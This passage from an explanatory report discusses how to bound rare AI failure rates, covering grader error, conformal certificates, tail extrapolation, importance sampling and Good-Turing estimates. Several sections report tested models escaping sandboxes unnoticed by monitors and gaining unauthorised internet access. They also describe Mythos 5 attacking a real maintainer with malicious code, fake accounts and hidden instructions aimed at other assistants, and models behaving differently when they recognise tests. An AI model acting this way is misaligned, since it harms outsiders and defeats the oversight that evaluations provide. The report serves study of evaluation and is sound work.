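Graders can be much worse than that. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) found that a language model acting as judge, with one call per answer, approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers. If the company's grader missed leaks at those rates, three million clean tests would support a limit between one in 620,000 and one in 60,000. Mouzouni's judges were marking answers to benchmark questions, and a leaked address may be easier to spot than a subtle mistake in an argument. Mouzouni also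 shows that repeating the judgement averages out a judge's random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

The company can measure *s* by planting known leaks among the replies and counting how many the grader finds. If the grader finds all of 300 planted leaks, the rule of three puts the share it misses below 1%. But this bound holds only for leaks like the planted ones. The testers invented those leaks, so they probably left out kinds they didn't think of.

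The grader also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, it produces about 1,000 false alarms per million requests, while an agent that leaks once in a million requests produces one real leak. Somebody must read about 3,000 flagged replies over the whole campaign, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. After hundreds of false alarms, the reader may dismiss a real leak, so *s* must describe the grader and the reader together. If each recognises 90% of the leaks that reach them, *s* is 81%. The company can reduce the reading by making the grader less sensitive, but then the grader will miss more leaks.

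### Testing the configuration that customers get

Testers often send requests to a model directly through a programming interface, while customers use a web page that adds instructions, earlier messages and filters. A test for data leaks may then overstate the failure rate, because the filters would have stopped some of the leaks. It may instead understate the rate, because the model can't leak data from earlier messages that the test left out.

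Some differences between testing and real use are deliberate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A misuse rate measured on Mythos would therefore not apply to Fable.

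The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The testers asked the model to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked the model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

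The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The test measured what the model could do when instructed to escape, which is useful for designing a monitor. Neither figure estimates how often the released product escapes from sandboxes in ordinary work, where nobody asks it to.

Refusals also depend on details that testers may not consider part of the configuration. Stanovsky and colleagues, whom Levy and Perl credit with the finding, showed that small formatting changes can flip a model's refusals. They conclude that approval based on benchmarks could "falsely certify unsafe systems". A test program that formats requests differently from the live product may therefore measure a different refusal rate.

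Sometimes the testers are wrong about how a test is configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

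### What a conformal certificate guarantees

Some statistical methods give a guarantee that holds whatever mistakes a system makes. Mouzouni's certificate uses one of them, conformal prediction. The tester takes a set of calibration questions whose correct answers are known and asks the system each one several times, say ten. For each question, the tester groups the answers that mean the same thing, ranks the groups by size, and notes the rank of the first acceptable answer, which is 1 if the most frequent answer is acceptable.

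The certificate's main figure, the reliability level, is the number of calibration questions with rank 1 divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of calibration questions. It estimates how often the system's most frequent answer is acceptable. Across the models and benchmarks Mouzouni tested, the reliability level ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

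The guarantee applies to a list of answers. The tester chooses an error rate, say 10%, and uses the calibration questions to decide how far down the ranking the list must go. For a new question, the list then has at least a 90% chance of containing an acceptable answer or carrying a flag that the right answer may not have been sampled. The guarantee holds for any number of calibration questions, and it holds for weaker systems too, though they get longer lists or more flags.

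The method assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Random requests from the agent's traffic would meet this condition if neither the traffic nor the agent changed, but school mathematics problems would not. The condition also fails if the agent treats calibration questions differently because it recognises them as a test.

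Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions. A system with a 90% guarantee could still fail every request about someone else's order, if those make up 1% of traffic. The reliability level is also an estimate, and Mouzouni calculates that a single calibration set overstates the true accuracy 40% to 47% of the time. The paper therefore adds lower bounds at 95% confidence, which are 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimates. The level also describes the most frequent of several answers, so it may not apply to a product that answers only once.

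Certifying a very low failure rate also takes a very large number of calibration questions. With 500 questions, the highest possible reliability level is 500/501, or 99.8%. A level of 99.9999% would take about a million questions with known answers. Mouzouni's method is useful for comparing how often systems make common mistakes, but it can't support the company's claim about leaks.

### When a model recognises the test

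A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it may be in a test, and it has become very common. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

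Counts of such remarks may miss some cases where a model recognises a test, because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out the steps. According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take those students up to about six minutes.

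A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. Learner drivers who know they are being examined still give the examiner accurate evidence if they drive just as carefully when unobserved. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic says almost nothing about how far Mythos 5.2 has it. For that model, Anthropic had an investigator examine readouts from inside the network and a judge score the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

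So awareness apparently affects choices, but the 43% doesn't measure whether the choices became safer or by how much. It also isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which includes any run in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

AISI has studied one case in unusual detail. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model was deliberately given internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and tried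 to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked them because it thought they weren't real, it might behave well whenever it knew that people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack.

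On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps because the full record no longer fits in its working memory. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a program without internet access simulated the results of its actions. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

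After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model about a situation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does there.

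Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. One was that a file of instructions for AI assistants in the project showed that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who used such assistants would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours finishing the task, but they call their evidence about the cause indirect.

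The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out how widespread the behaviour was. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
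| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour, because it mostly stopped when it met or expected a practical obstacle. It might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5's record looks better, because it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But if repeated runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, 100 scenarios without an attack can't put the upper bound on the attack rate much below 3%.

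Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models said this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models attack less because their training improved or because they recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this question.

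### How much recognition changes behaviour

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude from reading transcripts that models generally don't attack when they suspect an alignment test, and that this may partly explain Opus 5.5's improvement. 凤凰网 also mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

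By contrast, Mythos 5 attacked in simulations much as it had on the real internet, so a simulated test would have given a useful warning. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still attempted delivery in 32%. That result is ambiguous because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily than it would in real use, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. Suspecting a simulation can therefore raise the measured failure rate, while suspecting a test of its conduct can lead a model to behave better and lower it.

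The evidence is strong enough that testers should not assume an AI system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of *n* tests and never fails in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *a*) tests can reveal a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). If *a* were 0.96, three million clean tests would count as only 120,000, and the bound would be one in 40,000. This is a pessimistic use of AISI's figure, since a model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if a model recognised every test and behaved well only then, even a billion clean tests would leave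 its failure rate in use unknown.

### More realistic tests and replays

Testers can instead make the tests harder to recognise. The customer-service company is well placed to do this, because it can take real requests from its logs and run the new version of the agent on a private copy of the database as it stood when each request arrived. If the instructions, tools and filters also match the live product, the agent has little evidence that it is being tested.

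Long tasks are harder to replay. When a new model departs from the recorded steps, testers have to simulate what happens next, and the simulation may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it suspected a simulation too often. They are working on more realistic simulations.

Some models generate statements that they are in a simulation even during real use, so testers can compare how often these statements appear in replays and in live traffic. If the rates are equal, probably nothing in the replays reveals that they are tests. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the failure rates. A few hundred runs may be enough to reveal a difference for a behaviour as common as Mythos 5's attacks, but a leak that happens once in a million requests would require millions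 of runs of each version.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation. Mythos 5's attack on real people supports this advice, because the model had wrongly described them as simulated.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and some agents used it against outsiders. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. The new controls protect outsiders, but restricted internet access may also give a model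 another reason to suspect that it is being tested.

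## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

The customer-service company may be able to run only 10,000 realistic tests, but its one-in-a-million claim needs three million without a failure. Several statistical methods can draw more information from a limited number of tests. Some extrapolate from how close the system came to failing. Others concentrate the tests on dangerous requests, or estimate how much of real use the tests have missed. All of them rely on assumptions about cases that nobody tested.

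### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A single test shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. The elicitation probability is more informative because it distinguishes a query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts from one that does so once in a billion, even if both pass the test.

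Small probabilities of this kind are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

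Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast how dangerous the riskiest query will be in a much larger set. They first convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. They then rank the queries by score and calculate, for each one, the share of queries that score at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, that share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest.

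The next step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

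Here 1/*n* is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line to a larger *n*. Solving for ψ gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* queries, and *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts that score back into a probability.

Suppose the company measures elicitation probabilities for 1,000 requests. The riskiest causes a leak once in 10,000 attempts, the tenth riskiest once in a million, and those between them fall on a straight line. Moving from the top 1/100 of requests to the top 1/1,000 raises the probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, which divides the exponent by 1.5. If the line continues, each further factor of ten divides the exponent by 1.5 again. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a leak probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸. In a day's traffic of one million requests, the riskiest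 should have about a 6.5% chance of causing a leak. Sending each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have produced no leaks.

Measuring a probability of one in a million by repetition would take millions of answers to a single request. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence, which takes a single run of the model. The company could do the same with another customer's address. But the calculation leaves out answers that leak the address in different words, so it understates the danger.

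### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The table gives average errors, calculated on a logarithmic scale and converted to factors.

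| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Average error for the share of queries above a chosen probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful output | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

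The straight line does better because it is fitted without the ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones. Its forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A company that relies on a single forecast can't know whether it is one of the bad ones.

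The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same mix, and Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set more than about a thousand times larger than the test set. With only ten points, the line depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the sample. Weaknesses that the test queries don't trigger are harder to deal with. If a weakness affects only one request in 100,000, the 1,000 test requests will probably include none that trigger it. The ten highest scores then reflect other weaknesses, and extending their line doesn't reveal this one.

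Angell and colleagues later estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the chance of a single fixed sentence. They had a model reword 309 requests 25 times each, and used 30% of the rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every query in the 70% was a rewording of a request that also appeared in the 30%.

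### Fitting a curve to the model's confidence

The certificate that Levy and Perl propose uses another kind of extrapolation, called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). To test an image classifier, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one image and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can use their average and spread to calculate how often the confidence would cross the threshold for an error, even if no errors occurred in the test.

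Suppose a model's confidence in the wrong answer averages 10%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and an error occurs when it reaches 50%. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts the chance of crossing it below one in a quadrillion. A few hundred images are enough to calculate this number, but not to confirm that the scores still follow a normal curve so far from the data, because a normality test on a few hundred scores mostly checks the middle of the curve.

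Levy and Perl report that when researchers add random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often fail the normality test even after RoMA rescales them, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one such experiment, RoMA's estimate was still close, at 94.44% correct when the true figure was 94.61%. But a method that estimates a 5% error rate well may be useless for an error rate of one in a billion.

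An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category of images by averaging the results for many of them. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Levy and Perl suggest using this inequality to plan a test for a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. That test would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, 500 million times the 4.6 billion tests without a failure that plain sampling needs.

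Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had tried extrapolation on much smaller models. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose one particular next word, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. One method split each recorded internal state of the model into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method works only if the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find that the parts often don't, and that the method then mostly overestimates the probability of rare events.

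### Testing dangerous cases more often

Wu and Hilton got better results with importance sampling, in which testers look for actual failures. They draw dangerous cases more often than these occur in real use, then correct the estimate for this oversampling.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of request *x* in real use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the agent leaks on it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate *F* is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all requests. Now let *q*(*x*) be the probability of drawing *x* in a test that favours dangerous requests. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

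*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*)

Testers can therefore draw requests according to *q* and weight each leak by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Dividing the total weight by the number of tests gives an estimate of *F* that is correct on average.

As in the earlier example, suppose that 1% of the requests the agent receives are about someone else's order, and that it leaks on one in 10,000 of these and on no others. The true rate is one in a million, so 100,000 ordinary tests would probably show no leak. The company instead makes half of its 100,000 tests about someone else's order, and can expect five leaks among those 50,000. Such requests are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so each leak counts as 0.02. Five leaks then count as 0.1, and dividing by the 100,000 tests gives one in a million.

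The estimate can be far too low if the testers are wrong about which requests are dangerous. Suppose the agent also leaks on half of the requests that contain a forwarded email, and one in 100,000 requests contains one. This adds five leaks per million requests, so the true rate is six in a million. The testers don't know about this fault, so forwarded emails appear only by chance among the 50,000 other requests. In about 78% of such campaigns, none of them causes a leak and the estimate stays near one in a million. In most of the rest, one does, and because it counts as 1.98 leaks, the estimate rises to about 21 in a million. The average over all campaigns is correct, but most companies would run only one and get an estimate that is much too low.

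The testers would see no sign of this in the results, because the five leaks they expected would still appear. If they exclude forwarded emails, the estimate stays at one in a million however many tests they run. Importance sampling therefore requires every case that could produce a failure to have some chance of being selected, and the example shows that a very small chance isn't enough in practice.

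### Importance sampling inside a language model

Angell and colleagues apply the method to a model's answers, trying to estimate how often the model answers a given query harmfully. They build an unsafe version of the model to get more harmful answers. To do this, they measure the difference between the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add that difference while the model is writing. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To make sure every possible answer can still appear, they can mix in the original model's word choices or let the original model finish the answer.

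The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query and left out queries where none of those answers was harmful, so the check doesn't show whether the method works for much rarer harm. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

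The same estimates vary greatly with a query's wording. When asked one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. The most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the chance to 19%, although nobody had designed it as an attack. An accurate estimate for one query can therefore be badly wrong for another with nearly the same meaning.

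Wu and Hilton point out that if testers have to search for dangerous inputs and find none, the method's estimate will probably be zero. Parulekar and Liu report that this often happens with the rarest events, and argue that the choice of method should depend on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. When they penalised the two about equally, their own method usually did better than the one that pairs parts of internal states. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the more serious error in a safety claim, because a false zero could put a dangerous system into use, while an overestimate wastes some effort.

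### Approaching a rare failure in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that requires a measure of how bad each response is, but not the model's weights or a guess about which inputs are dangerous. One of the behaviours studied is writing far too much, which wastes computing power, so the measure for it is the length of the response.

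RareTrap sends 1,000 prompts to the model and keeps the 100 that produced the longest responses. It makes small changes to these and keeps only the changed prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest response from the 100. This gives a new set of 1,000, and the process repeats. Each round keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest responses, so if 30% of the prompts reach the target length after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or three in 10,000.

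Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap with 3,700 prompts to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort produces at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on 3.35 prompts in 10,000. Plain sampling with as many prompts would have found about one such response, while RareTrap collected hundreds to study. The advantage grows for rarer events, because each tenfold drop in frequency requires about 900 more prompts with RareTrap but ten times as many with plain sampling. However, Eshra and colleagues compared the two methods on only four combinations of model and behaviour, and they don't claim that RareTrap is accurate for much rarer events.

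These probabilities also don't describe ordinary use, because RareTrap's prompts are unlike what customers write. It generates them from random numbers, which it turns into strings of 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For one Nvidia model, the share of overlong responses fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict failures in use.

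A search for long responses can move gradually towards its target, because a response of 19,000 tokens is nearly as bad as one of 20,000. But a leak either happens or it doesn't, so the company would also need a graded measure of danger, perhaps the elicitation probability, to guide its search. Even then, the search would miss leaks that have no milder cases leading up to them.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

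Much testing is done only to find failures. In red teaming, for example, people or programs attack a system to discover its weaknesses. If a red team gets the agent to leak on 30 of 100 attempts, the company learns that leaks are possible and what to repair, but not how often customers will cause them, because the attackers chose requests they thought were likely to work.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe the same gap in aviation. Suppose testers find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes an aircraft's ground warning sound too late. A certification authority also has to know how often aircraft get into that situation. Ray and Thakkar argue that this rate matters even if engineers can repair the fault, because it can determine whether a repair is necessary, and the repaired version may need a measured failure rate too.

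Developers of driverless cars face this problem because they increasingly rely on scenario-based testing. They put the car, often in a simulator, into chosen situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. This avoids driving hundreds of millions of uneventful miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a car can pass tests in every listed scenario and its crash rate can still be unknown. To estimate that rate, testers would have to weight the results by how common each scenario is on real roads.

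Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing hundreds of these could improve safety less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Zhao and colleagues also ask whether chosen scenarios or ordinary driving will find a given fault sooner. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 road situations, and the developer can test 10,000 situations. If it draws them at random from ordinary driving, it has a 37% chance of missing the fault. Now suppose it divides the tests equally among 100 scenarios, only one of which contains the fault. If that scenario makes up 0.1% of driving, the car fails in a tenth of such situations, and 100 tests will almost certainly reveal the fault.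 If the scenario makes up 10% of driving, the car fails in only one in 1,000 of them, and 100 tests have a 90% chance of missing the fault. Chosen scenarios therefore work better here than ordinary driving when the dangerous situation is rare on the road, and worse when it is common.

Simulation adds its own error. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 17 near-misses in 500 road situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, and the simulator fails because the data give only 83%. This check would be nearly useless for very rare crashes, because the small road sample would contain no crashes and a simulator that wrongly produced none would seem to match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also want evidence about the simulator's physical models and how its developers built it.

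### Setting a bound for each part

The company's claim also requires an upper bound on the failure rate, which is stronger than an estimate. In the first directed test above, the company ran 50,000 tests on requests about someone else's order and found five leaks. It ran another 50,000 on all other requests and found none. To be 95% confident in both groups' bounds, it can allow each a 2.5% chance of error. The first group then adds at most 2.3 leaks per million requests to the overall rate. The second could add as many as 73, because 50,000 tests without a leak can't rule out any smaller number.

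The directed test therefore supports an overall limit of only about one leak in 13,000 requests. If the company had drawn all 100,000 requests at random and seen no leak, it could have claimed a limit of one in 33,000. Concentrating on dangerous requests gave a much better estimate of the known fault but a weaker limit on everything else.

Ray and Thakkar solve this problem for conventional software by proving that parts of the input space are safe. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into parts according to the branches in its code. It tries to prove that the program always behaves correctly, or always fails, on each part. Where it can't, it runs the program on random inputs from that part and calculates a confidence bound. The total uncertainty is the sum of these bounds, each weighted by its part's share of real use, plus the share of real use in parts that the tool has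 neither proved nor sampled.

In one example, a proof shows that a safety monitor cannot fail on inputs below 50. Every test can then go to inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. Each of these tests is 176 times as informative as a test on a random input. In an experiment with a program that classifies server loads, DiSE reached a decision after about 520 runs, even in cases where plain sampling had not reached one after 200,000.

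If proofs cover all but a share *w* of real use, showing a failure rate below *τ* at 95% confidence takes 3*w*/*τ* tests without a failure, instead of 3/*τ*. For a rate of one in a billion, proofs covering 99.9% of use reduce the number of tests needed from three billion to three million.

DiSE works on programs that process whole numbers, and nobody could list the branches of a language model in this way. But engineers may be able to prove that, for 99.9% of requests, the database gives the agent no data about other customers. Then 3,000 tests without a failure on the remaining 0.1% would support the company's one-in-a-million claim. The company must know that share accurately, because if it is really 1%, the same tests support a limit of only one in 100,000. Ray and Thakkar also assume that testers know the operational profile exactly, and leave uncertain profiles to future work.

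### Estimating how much the tests have not seen

All these methods work better when the tests include every important kind of request. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, indicates how far a sample is from that goal. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind not in the sample by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the number of cases.

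This works because a request whose kind appears only once in the sample would have been of a new kind if it had arrived last. The next request should be of a new kind about as often as such requests occur in the sample. If the company sorts 10,000 randomly chosen requests into kinds and finds 200 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 200/10,000, or 2%. With a million requests a day, about 20,000 would be of kinds missing from the sample.

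*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a guarantee for this estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error after *N* independent cases is at most

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*)

For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the company can guarantee only that new kinds make up no more than about 7% of its traffic. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 26 million requests. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the margin is larger than the usual error. In simulations with 100 kinds, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the true share and varied less as the sample grew.

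The estimate also depends on how the company defines a kind of request. If it sorts requests into 40 broad topics, it will probably see every topic many times and get an estimate of zero. If it treats each exact wording as a separate kind, nearly every request will be new. The useful kinds are those that affect whether the agent leaks, but the company may not know what they are. If nobody thought to record whether a request contained a forwarded email, the estimate can't show that such requests are missing.

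Even a perfect Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure how the agent will act in new situations or how bad the results will be. The agent might handle all 20,000 new requests correctly, or expose every customer's records on one of them. If new kinds of request make up 2% of traffic, the agent would have to leak on fewer than one in 20,000 of them to stay below one leak in a million requests overall, and the estimate gives no evidence that it will.

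The method suits software testing because a computer can define the kinds automatically. A tester might feed a million random inputs to a program and record the path each one takes through the code. If 50 paths appear only once, the next input has about a one-in-20,000 chance of taking a new path. The tester can use this estimate to decide whether further testing is worthwhile, though a path already seen can still contain a fault that only certain values trigger.

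*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning systems in use. It estimates how much of real use falls into situations with too little data to support a reliability claim, including situations that appear a few times. This standard is stricter and more useful than counting only new situations. After one request with a forwarded email, such requests are no longer new, but showing that the agent leaks on fewer than one in 10,000 of them takes about 30,000 tests of that kind without a leak. The framework can also help engineers decide when a system should decline to act.

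### What each method assumes about the unseen cases

The methods answer different questions, so a company could use several of them. The table compares what each one takes for granted.

| Method | What it gives | Assumption about cases nobody saw |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten highest scores | A forecast for the riskiest queries | Their risk continues the trend among the riskiest queries in the test |
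| RoMA | The chance of an error near a given input | The confidence scores keep the shape of a bell curve far beyond the data |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of the failure rate | They contain no important group of failures that the tests rarely or never reach |
| RareTrap | An estimate for a chosen set of prompts | Small changes to moderately bad cases lead to the worst ones |
| Separate bounds for each part | An upper bound on the failure rate | The proofs are correct, and testers know how common each part is |
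| Good-Turing estimate | The share of use that is of a new kind | They come from the same mix of requests, and the chosen kinds capture the differences that matter |

Separate bounds are the best starting point for the claim of fewer than one leak in a million requests, because engineers can check the proofs and measure the shares. The other methods are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. A leak found by a directed test is real whatever the testers assumed, but if the test finds none, the company still has to explain why its testers would have known where to look.

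## Predicting behaviour in situations nobody tested

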